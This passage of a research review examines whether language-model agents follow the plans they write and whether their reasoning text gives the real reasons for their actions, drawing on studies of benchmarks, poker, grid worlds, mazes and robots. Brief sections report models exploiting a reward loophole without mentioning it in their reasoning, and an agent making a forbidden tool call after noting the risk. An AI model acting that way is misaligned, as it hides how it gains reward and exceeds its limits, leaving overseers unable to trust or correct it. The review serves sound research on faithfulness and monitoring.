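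The premise is therefore out of date as a general claim about finding valid plans. But planners still use far less computing power, and they remain well ahead when the plan has to be optimal. Gemini's results also varied between types of task. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, where the same planner solved 31.

Explaining a conflict such as {C, M} requires a plan that includes the cooking, a plan that includes the match, and a proof that no plan includes both. A language model that plans well can supply the two plans, and a validator can check them. But finding valid plans, however many, doesn't prove that no plan includes both. A conventional planner can prove this for a task like this one by ruling out every possible plan that does.

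Language models have often failed even to notice that a task is impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks. They wrongly claimed that a solvable task had no plan in one of 1,440 runs. The models included GPT-4o, so current models may do much better.

There is also evidence that these are separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about planning tasks and analysed which ones each model got right. Two abilities explained the results better than one, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other. The first, judging whether an action can run and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer reasoning text. The second, working out which facts can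 ever become true and which landmarks every plan has to pass through, hardly improved. Answering a "why not" question often depends on this second ability. But the largest models had only 27 billion parameters, so these findings may not apply to frontier models.

"Why not" questions can also mislead a language model, because they imply that there is a reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model an optimal course plan and asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3. It replied that this would violate the prerequisites of other courses. In fact, semester 3 would have been just as good. Their system could tell the student this because its solver found no conflict.

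## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they write?

When an agent writes "take out the paycheck, pack the dictionary, leave for the office", the plan explains its next three actions only if the agent follows it, and nothing in the agent's loop makes it do so. Researchers therefore measure plan adherence, how closely an agent's actions match the plan it stated beforehand.

### Checking the steps in order

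Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four sets of tasks: 134 household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, another 204 from WebArena, and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The model first chose one of four planning modes and wrote a plan to match:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps.
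- A sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step.
- A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals and those into smaller steps.
- A search plan lists several competing ways to do the task.

An ordinary agent loop then received the plan in its prompt. Afterwards, a rule-based program removed any text from the plan that didn't describe an action and searched the execution trace for actions that matched the remaining steps. It counted the plan as followed only if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

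The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the plan, first for all plans and then by the number of steps.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
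| | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. Something about WebArena's tasks other than plan length must make plans easier to follow, because each model did better there than elsewhere at every length shown here. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher figures to WebArena's short plans, but in their own table these plans are no shorter than those for SWE-bench.

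In most cases, agents carried out a smaller share of their longer plans, partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that carries out each step 90% of the time will complete 59% of its five-step plans but only 35% of its ten-step plans. The rule doesn't explain the whole decline. On ALFWorld, the share of plans Gemma carried out fell from 50% to 5% when the plans were about two steps longer, whereas a constant rate per step would have left it at about 36%. The type of plan matters too. Gemma carried out 49% of its sequential plans on ALFWorld but less than 1% of its hierarchical ones, which were more than twice as long.

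The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because people often disagree about whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 with each other, and the program scored 0.31 with one and 0.34 with the other. The program is therefore about as reliable as another person.

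### Two pillows and a sofa

One published ALFWorld trace shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent carries out its plan. The agent has to put two pillows on a sofa and plans to fetch them one at a time.

| Planned step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Find a pillow | Went to the sofa |
| Go there and take it | Went to the armchair and took pillow 1 |
| (not in the plan) | Tried to take pillow 2 as well, then checked what it was carrying |
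| Put the pillow on the sofa | Went to the sofa and issued two commands to put pillow 1 there |
| Find the second pillow | (no separate action) |
| Go there and take it | Went to the armchair and took pillow 2 |
| Put it on the sofa | Went to the sofa and put pillow 2 there |

Oota and colleagues don't report the program's result for this run, but by their rule the agent followed its plan. Every step that calls for an action matches one the agent took, in the right order, and the early attempt to take pillow 2 counts as an extra action.

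That attempt evidently failed, because the agent later took the same pillow from the same armchair. The agent passes the program's check because of this failure. If the attempt had succeeded, the agent could have carried both pillows to the sofa in one trip. The order would then have been take, take, put, put instead of the planned order of take, put, take, put, and the program would have reported a departure from the plan even though the agent had found a quicker way to do the task.

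The program also doesn't check whether an action had any effect. The agent's first command to put pillow 1 on the sofa probably failed, since the agent immediately tried again with different wording, but either command could count as a match.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

An agent often writes its plan before it knows where things are, so it may have good reason to depart from it later. A person who plans to look for a tomato in the fridge and then sees one on the counter should not open the fridge.

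*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in software repair. It analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The plan came from the developers' instructions rather than from the agent: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and validate the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems, where the bug report probably contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For two of the other models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

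Following the plan sometimes did harm. In some runs, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test as instructed, then kept changing the code without passing the test. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the solution in training, but still conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

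They also use a graded score that combines the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and a penalty for unplanned phases. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has completed two of four planned phases in the right order, with nothing extra, so it scores the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63. Oota and colleagues' rule would count this run as a failure. The graded score shows how far the agent strayed from the plan, but neither measure shows why. The agent may have lost track of the plan, learned something that made a step unnecessary, or run out of time.

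In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that considers why an agent changed its plan. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. One language model judges whether the actions follow the current plan, including any revisions. Another judges the quality of the plan and, if the agent has replanned, whether the new plan deals with what made the change necessary. An agent that finds the fridge locked and writes a new plan to search the counter would pass both tests.

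On 59 traces from a group of research agents, the full set of judges found 95% of the errors of all types that human experts had marked, compared with 55% for a single judge. But the judge of plan quality, which has to decide whether a change was justified, at first found only 52% of the errors in its own category. Automatically improving its instructions raised this to 76%.

The framework also depends on the agent writing down changes to its plan. If the agent takes the tomato from the counter without recording the change, its actions no longer match its latest plan, even if they are sensible. Two of the three agent systems in the study didn't record explicit plans in their traces, so Jia and colleagues couldn't use the plan judges on them.

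A planning model would allow a more exact test. A program could add the new observation to the current state and check whether the rest of the old plan was still an optimal way to reach the goal. If it wasn't, the agent had a reason to change the plan. With a text plan, a judge has to rely on the agent's account and the judge's own general knowledge to decide whether the agent had such a reason.

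### Making a program enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues address this by having a program control the order of the steps. The model still chooses a planning mode, but the program passes the task to an executor built for that mode. The predefined executor gives the model one planned step at a time and never changes the plan. The sequential executor prompts for a revised plan after each step, and the hierarchical executor divides the goal into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The search executor tries up to four candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best attempt.

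The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 solved.

| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Executor for the mode the model chose | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Best single executor for all tasks | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Oota and colleagues highlight the gains from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, but these come from using the same executor for every task, whatever mode the model chose. They also identified the best executor from its results on these same tasks. The third row is the fairer comparison for an agent that is supposed to do what it declares, and the gain on ALFWorld there is still large.

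Extra attempts account for only part of the gain from search. An ordinary agent without a plan solved 53% of ALFWorld tasks when it had three attempts at each and the same kind of judge picked one. On SWE-bench, however, this simple method solved 41%, almost as many as the executors for the chosen modes did.

The executors often didn't complete the plans. Hierarchical plans worked best on SWE-bench, but in the run for which Oota and colleagues report completion, DeepSeek finished an average of 2 of its 14 planned steps per task. It completed the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks, so its higher success rate can't come from carrying out the plan in full. Dividing the problem into smaller pieces, or querying the model more often, may have helped in itself.

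Several of the executors' prompts even label each step a "HINT" that the model should ignore if the task needs something else. Oota and colleagues didn't run their matching program on the executors, because the executors' records already establish the order of the steps. But those records only show that the executor handed out the steps in order, so a user would still have to look at the agent's actions to learn whether it did them.

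### Matching a plan without being guided by it

An agent's actions can also match a plan that had no effect on them. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, the agents still followed much of the usual repair procedure, which they had probably learned in training. A plan explains an action only if a different plan could have led the agent to act differently.

*The Default Trap* (2026) describes a direct way to test whether an agent uses its plan. The agent does the same task in every run, with one of two plans or with none. The plans differ in only one way, such as whether they tell the agent to look up hotel ratings or prices first. The runs without a plan show what the agent does by default. If it looks up ratings first anyway, it will appear to follow the ratings plan whether or not it uses that plan.

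Liu and colleagues' results suggest that plans have some influence. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and lowered DeepSeek-R1's the most, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate. But some effects of changing the instructions had little to do with the plan's content. When the researchers added a final step to summarise the changes, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls in 413 runs.

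Earlier reasoning text in general also affects what agents do. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), researchers generated an agent's next action 16 times with all the reasoning text from its previous turns and 16 times without it. On one tool-use benchmark, removing the text detectably changed the mix of actions in 38% of turns. But reasoning text includes much more than plans, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from plans.

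### How quickly a plan fades

Agents nearly always carry out a decision they state just before acting, but a plan may be dozens of steps old when one of its steps is due. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied how long a plan continues to affect a model's internal activity. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks and asked it for a step-by-step plan before its second action. They then replayed the same actions and observations to the model, leaving out the request and the plan.

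They compared the model's hidden states just before each action in the two versions, with and without the plan. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to its next piece of text. The difference is 1 − cos(h_A, h_B), where h_A is the hidden state with the plan and h_B is the one without it, and it is zero when the two point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers of the model, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

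This doesn't mean that the model had forgotten the plan by the second action. Mehta and Datta list several problems with such an interpretation:

- The two histories differ in length, in the position of each piece of text and in the structure of the conversation, as well as in the plan. Any other inserted text might also have changed the hidden states.
- The replay includes the reasoning that the agent wrote after seeing the plan. This text can repeat parts of the plan, which puts them back into the version that is supposed to lack it.
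- In a smaller test with Qwen3, a model that generates long reasoning text, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

The plan can also matter indirectly after the difference has shrunk. If it led the agent to the armchair, both histories record that the agent is there, and the next action may follow from that. The plan has then influenced the second action through the first, but the comparison can't detect this because the first action is the same in both histories.

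Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent loses most of its history, as can happen when a long task no longer fits in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs with its full history, but in 22.0% with only its basic instructions and the last four messages. Its success rate was 20.7% when it also kept the plan, and 24.7% when it was occasionally reminded of the plan. The agent apparently needed to know what it had already seen and done, which wasn't in the plan. The records of individual tasks are missing, so the small differences between the shortened versions mean little, but there is no sign that keeping the plan made up for the lost history.

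Liu and colleagues found that reminders helped, which seems to conflict with this result, but their agents received the reminders in addition to their history, and the tasks and models were different. A reminder may help an agent that has drifted into irrelevant files, but it doesn't record details such as where the agent left the second pillow.

### A robot that ignored where its plan told it to go

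The clearest evidence that a system can succeed without using its plan comes from a robot. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system with a planner and an executor that moves the arm. The planner takes camera images and an instruction and writes a list of waypoints, each with a target position, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the time allowed to get there. The executor turns each waypoint into movements, but it can also use the images and the instruction.

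To test whether the executor used the target positions, the researchers replaced each one with the arm's current position, which amounted to telling the arm to stay where it was. The robot still succeeded in 91.0% of 500 simulated runs, exactly as often as with the real plan. The target positions also had little effect in separate measurements on 64 stretches of movement. The executor generates movements partly at random, and erasing the target changed them only 0.6% as much as a new random draw did, while a different camera image changed them 281% as much. The executor could evidently work out where to go from the images and the instruction, without the planner's target positions.

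The planner and the executor see the same scene, and both might choose the cup that the instruction mentions. The arm would then go to the cup named in the plan, but the plan would not have caused the movement. A check of whether the arm followed the plan could easily miss this.

Making the executor depend more on the plan was not enough alone. When Xie and colleagues fed the target into every layer of the executor, its movements responded strongly to the plan, but success fell to 15%. In training, the distance to the target had been almost the same as the sum of the movements the executor had to produce, so it could get good results by working backwards from the target, with little use of the images. In the test runs, it failed to correct its movements by sight.

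The successful redesign gives the targets extra influence only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. During training, the researchers also made the targets imprecise and sometimes hid them, so the executor still had to use the images. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 percentage points. The plan therefore made a difference, but the robot still succeeded in about 89% of runs without its target positions.

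Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and built the original system for this comparison, so other robots may behave differently. The waypoints are numbers rather than sentences, so they were easy to erase without changing anything else. A similar test of a text plan would have to change one step while leaving the rest of the prompt intact, as *The Default Trap* does with ratings and prices.

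## Does the text before an action give the real reasons for it?

When Xie and colleagues erased the target positions from their robot's plan, the robot still usually succeeded. The reasons that a language-model agent writes just before it acts could have just as little effect on what it does. They explain the action faithfully only if they lead to the stated decision and that decision leads to the action.

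In the briefcase errand, an agent might write that the paycheck is in the briefcase and has to stay at home, so it will take the paycheck out. If it then carries the briefcase to the office unopened, the link from decision to action has failed, and anyone with the execution trace can see this. If the agent takes the paycheck out, but would have tried to do so even after writing that it was in a drawer, the link from reasons to decision has failed. The trace doesn't show this second failure, because the text and the action match.

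### A poker rule stated and then broken

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested the two links separately with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. A simple rule gives a reference action for each decision by comparing the player's equity, or chance of winning the hand, with the pot odds. The pot odds are the price of staying in divided by what the pot will hold after the player pays. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising. A program estimated the true equity from 500 simulations per decision.

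The models' actions matched their stated decisions almost every time. Wang had the models write their decision on a labelled line before the action. Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. The table shows how often the decision and the action disagreed.

| Model | Labelled decision | Decision guessed from the text |
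|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | No usable figure |

Reasoning about poker mentions several actions, so the crude program often picked one that the model had considered and rejected. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that these agents contradict themselves in about a quarter of their decisions. But the low figures are less impressive than they look, because the model writes the action right after the label and only has to repeat it.

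For the link from reasons to decision, Wang asked Haiku to write out its estimates and the rule as well. One hand went like this:

| Line | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold below the pot odds, raise if more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

This rule requires a raise whenever equity is above 0.217, so the case wasn't borderline. Haiku added, "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

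Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and 653 of these errors had all four lines. Of those 653, 38% had an equity estimate that was far off and 29% were borderline cases. In the remaining third (218 decisions), the estimate was reasonable but Haiku broke the rule it had just written down. All but one of these 218 decisions were too cautious. Part of this asymmetry may arise because the rule is aggressive, and when it requires a raise, any mistake is a cautious one.

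Wang's instructions gave Haiku the rule and told it to write the rule out, so the line may show only that Haiku can copy. The remark about marginal strength may be closer to the real reason for the decision. But the remark comes after the decision in the log, so writing it can't have influenced the decision, and nobody tested whether the remark was true.

In another run, Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the hand. Violations fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and Wang interprets this as a sign that hedging had led the model to override the rule. But the new instructions also said that the model must raise when the numbers required it, "even with a weak-looking hand", so that command alone could explain the improvement.

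The weakness also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the stated rule in only 8.4% of its errors, while about half came from poor estimates of equity. Its stated reasons were more often wrong about the cards than inconsistent with its decision.

### When an agent settles on a move

Wang compared finished texts, but Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined how a decision forms while the agent is still generating text. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid, generated reasoning text and chose one of four directions.

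The researchers cut off the text at up to 80 points per decision, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each direction. They counted the model as committed once its preferred direction no longer changed at any later point. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the text. In 753 decisions, they could also identify a sentence that announced the final choice. The model had committed before that sentence in all but one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model generates one at a time).

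This doesn't mean that the agent had decided before it began to write. In the first tenth of the text, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The announcing sentence also comes late by definition, because no later sentence may mention a different move. Only 37% of decisions had settled before the first sentence that considers any move.

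Two further experiments changed the text to see whether the action would change too. In the first, the model received the grid from one decision and the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. The move that belonged to the transplanted text then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the text was cut, and the move that belonged to the grid had 0.13 to 0.17. In the second, the researchers added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct:

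| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Cases in which the model switched |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

Both sets of results can be true because the text can influence a decision long before the agent states it. Suppose the agent starts by writing that the key is two cells above it. That sentence partly determines everything the agent generates afterwards, and "up" may soon become its stable preference. The agent then discusses the other three directions for several hundred tokens and ends with "so I'll go up". It had settled on that choice before writing the last sentence, but a different first sentence could have led to a different choice.

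The early commitment is a reason to distrust the later part of the text. If the agent writes that it considered going left but found the route longer, this looks like a reason for going up, but the agent may have already preferred up before comparing the routes. The transplants show that changing the text often changes the action. They also show that text can steer an agent without containing a reason, since the added sentence usually led to the move without giving any argument for it.

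The two interventions have limits. Transplanted reasoning may describe the agent's position in the other grid, so the model could be acting on wrong facts rather than following the transplanted reasons. The researchers also required an answer immediately after the change, so the model had no chance to notice the mistake and correct it.

### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

Okcu and colleagues named their paper after a different mismatch, between the information an agent has and the action it takes. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's hidden states. This gives a probability for each possible state, which serves as the agent's estimated belief. From the moves the agent had made, they estimated how much it valued being in each state. The belief-action gap is then

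gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the chosen move.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell 1 and a 20% chance that it is in cell 2. Going up is worth 3 from cell 1 and nothing from cell 2, so its expected value is 2.4. Going left is worth 1 from cell 1 and 2 from cell 2, so its expected value is 1.2. If those are the two best moves and the agent goes left, the gap is 1.2.

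Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer without reasoning text and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes located the agent less precisely after the reasoning than before, so the smaller gap doesn't seem to come from the agent having a better idea of where it was. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the agent act on information it already has. But the estimated values are a weak basis for this conclusion, because in situations not used for fitting they predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29% without it, and random guessing would get 25%.

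In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall, even though the model correctly said the way was blocked each time the researchers asked it separately about the same grid. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a model can describe the surroundings correctly without that description guiding the action.

It was also hard to explain changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning as the result of correcting factual mistakes. The preferred move changed 682 times in one set of decisions, but the model's answers to questions about its surroundings switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The questions covered only the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so the answers would not have shown whether the model had a new idea about the route.

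### Early tests of faithfulness

Researchers already had evidence in 2023 that reasoning text can omit what decides an answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that otherwise defends such text, describes how Turpin and colleagues showed this. They built sets of similar questions that differed in a feature that nudged the model towards one answer. The feature changed the answers, but the reasoning never mentioned it, so some of the question's influence on the answer must have bypassed what the text said.

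In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the text short, paraphrased it or added mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In one family of models, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its text more than both smaller and larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether this pattern holds for other models, and its title points to a problem with the measure. A model that can answer correctly without the text will seem unfaithful, whatever the text says.

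Training models to reason at length made the text only a little more faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that faithfulness rose at first but soon levelled off. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), when the models in that study used a hint, they mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a loophole that gave a high score. The models learned to exploit the loophole, and on most of the tasks they almost never said so.

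Many researchers nevertheless treat reasoning text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text in a model or dataset, 244 also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

### The case against reading the text as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, the published version of *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that there is no general reason to expect a model's intermediate text to mean anything to a human reader. This is a stronger claim than that the text is sometimes unfaithful. In the best-known training methods, a program checks the final answer and rewards the model for getting it right, whatever the intermediate text contains. Text that resembles human reasoning may simply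 imitate the human writing in the training data. They don't rule out that the text can be meaningful, but they argue that users can't rely on this and that trust should be based on checking the solution. They also cite a study in which seeing the reasoning text, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every intermediate step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Each maze came with a correct path and the search trace of A*, the algorithm that model reconciliation also uses to search through planning models. Each entry in the trace records that A* has added a cell to its list of candidates or has finished with it, and gives the number of steps taken to reach the cell and the estimated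 distance to the goal. If the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5), the neighbouring cell (1,4) is one step from the start and has an estimated distance of 2, one column plus one row.

The researchers then swapped the search traces, so each maze kept its own correct path but got the trace of an unrelated maze. A checker replayed the traces the trained models generated and rejected any with an illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

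| Training mazes | Search traces in training | Correct paths, same type of maze | Valid traces among these | Correct paths, open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

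Generating a search trace helped a lot in the loop-free mazes, even when the trace had nothing to do with the maze. In a smaller experiment that mixed matching and swapped traces, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model needs a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one.

In a separate test, the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 88% on mazes as hard as those in training to 52% on the hardest mazes. For the model trained on scattered walls with correct traces, further training that rewarded only correct paths raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of valid traces from 81% to 43%. The same further training also raised accuracy for the model trained on loop-free mazes, but nearly all of its traces stayed valid.

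The swapping experiment shows that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but a model trained on relevant text may still use the content of that text. In familiar mazes, the first model's traces were valid for 97.7% of its correct paths, so the traces and paths were closely connected there.

### What happened when the problems were arithmetic

A later study from some of the same researchers gives a more complicated picture. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models, with 124 million parameters, on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the test problems up to 23. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

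| Worked solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First tenth of the sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Puduppully and colleagues stress that the model trained on swapped solutions still answered 82% of familiar problems. But a model that wrote no solution did better, so the irrelevant text didn't help here, unlike in the mazes. On harder problems, only models whose solutions kept most of their content did well. The scrambled version worked because it kept the names and numbers and left most of the solution intact. So a solution can be useful to the model even if we can't read part of it.

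The model trained only on correct solutions also produced invalid ones, though nobody had trained it to hide anything. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations. About half of these solutions had no mistakes in form or arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands per manatee still gets the right sum, because both numbers are 21.

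Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems wrote down only the necessary steps, and took this as evidence that the models worked out in advance what they needed. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculated everything in the problem, necessary or not. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of this model's solutions had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The original model had therefore learned to leave out unnecessary steps largely from its training examples.

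They also asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. The share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and nearly all the extra steps belonged to the solution of the old question. This suggests that habit plays a part, but more than 96% of the correct answers still contained only the steps the new question required, so the model must have had some ability to select steps.

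### The case for reading it anyway

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that reasoning text can't be taken at face value, but argues that it may still be informative. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a story about how it reached its answer. METR's experiments suggested that this scratchpad might contain enough for a developer to notice a problem, even if it leaves out a great deal.

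One commenter on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* argues that the text should show a model's reasoning when a task needs a long chain of steps that depend on each other. The model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. It can notice a hint or a simple loophole without writing anything down, so it is not surprising when the text leaves these out. This argument is weaker for newer models that need less text, such as GPT-6 Astra, but it gives a reason to expect more from the text when a task is hard for the model.

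In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this difference in two models much larger than those in the maze and arithmetic studies, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its hidden states, and compared these predictions with those of another language model that read only the text. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%.

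On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the general questions but 0.012 on the harder science questions, where the two rose at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so hard questions don't guarantee informative text.

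Signs of doubt in the text, such as going back on an earlier step, appeared about half as often per step in DeepSeek-R1's answers when the probe was confident throughout, so they were also somewhat meaningful. But the researchers found that neither changes in the text nor changes in the probe's prediction consistently came first, so a sentence that begins "wait" doesn't reliably mark when the answer changed. And a probe only shows that information is present. When Okcu and colleagues edited hidden states that predicted how firmly their agent had decided, targeted edits produced the intended move no more often than a random edit did.

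### What carries over to agents

The maze and arithmetic models learned a single type of problem from scratch. Experiments on them can show that a correct answer may follow invalid text, or a wrong answer valid text, but not how often this happens in an agent that repairs software. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results after further training a language model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes, but that model is still far from a frontier model working with tools. Boppana and colleagues used large models, though only on multiple-choice questions. Of the main experiments here, only the poker and grid-world studies tested agents, and those agents chose from a handful of actions at each step.

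Kambhampati and colleagues apply their objection to an agent's reasoning text but not to its tool calls. The program that receives a tool call must be able to interpret it, so a call to delete a file has a definite meaning even if the paragraph before it has none. The call also commits the agent to an action that may be impossible to undo.

Unlike an answer to a single question, an agent's reasoning text can also affect what the agent does later, because it stays in the prompt or the agent's memory, where later steps build on it (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Verify Before You Commit*). In that paper's example, an agent identifies a series of books correctly, but only by assuming that a phrase reminds it of a certain title, which presupposes the answer. If the agent stores that assumption as a fact, it may affect decisions long after the first question. The reasoning would then be a real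 cause of what the agent does, even though it was unsound.

The text can also be informative when the action goes against it. *Mind the GAP* looks for cases where an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning and then makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The warning doesn't explain the call, and may make it more puzzling, but it would still alert a person or program monitoring the agent.

Text can therefore be useful without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this distinction for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Reasoning text may improve a robot's performance without reflecting what determines its movements. To test this, the researchers edit the images and check whether the stated justification and the action change. For example, if a robot says it is stopping for a box, one could remove the box from the image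 and see whether the robot still stops. This resembles deleting the paycheck from the briefcase in the planning model.

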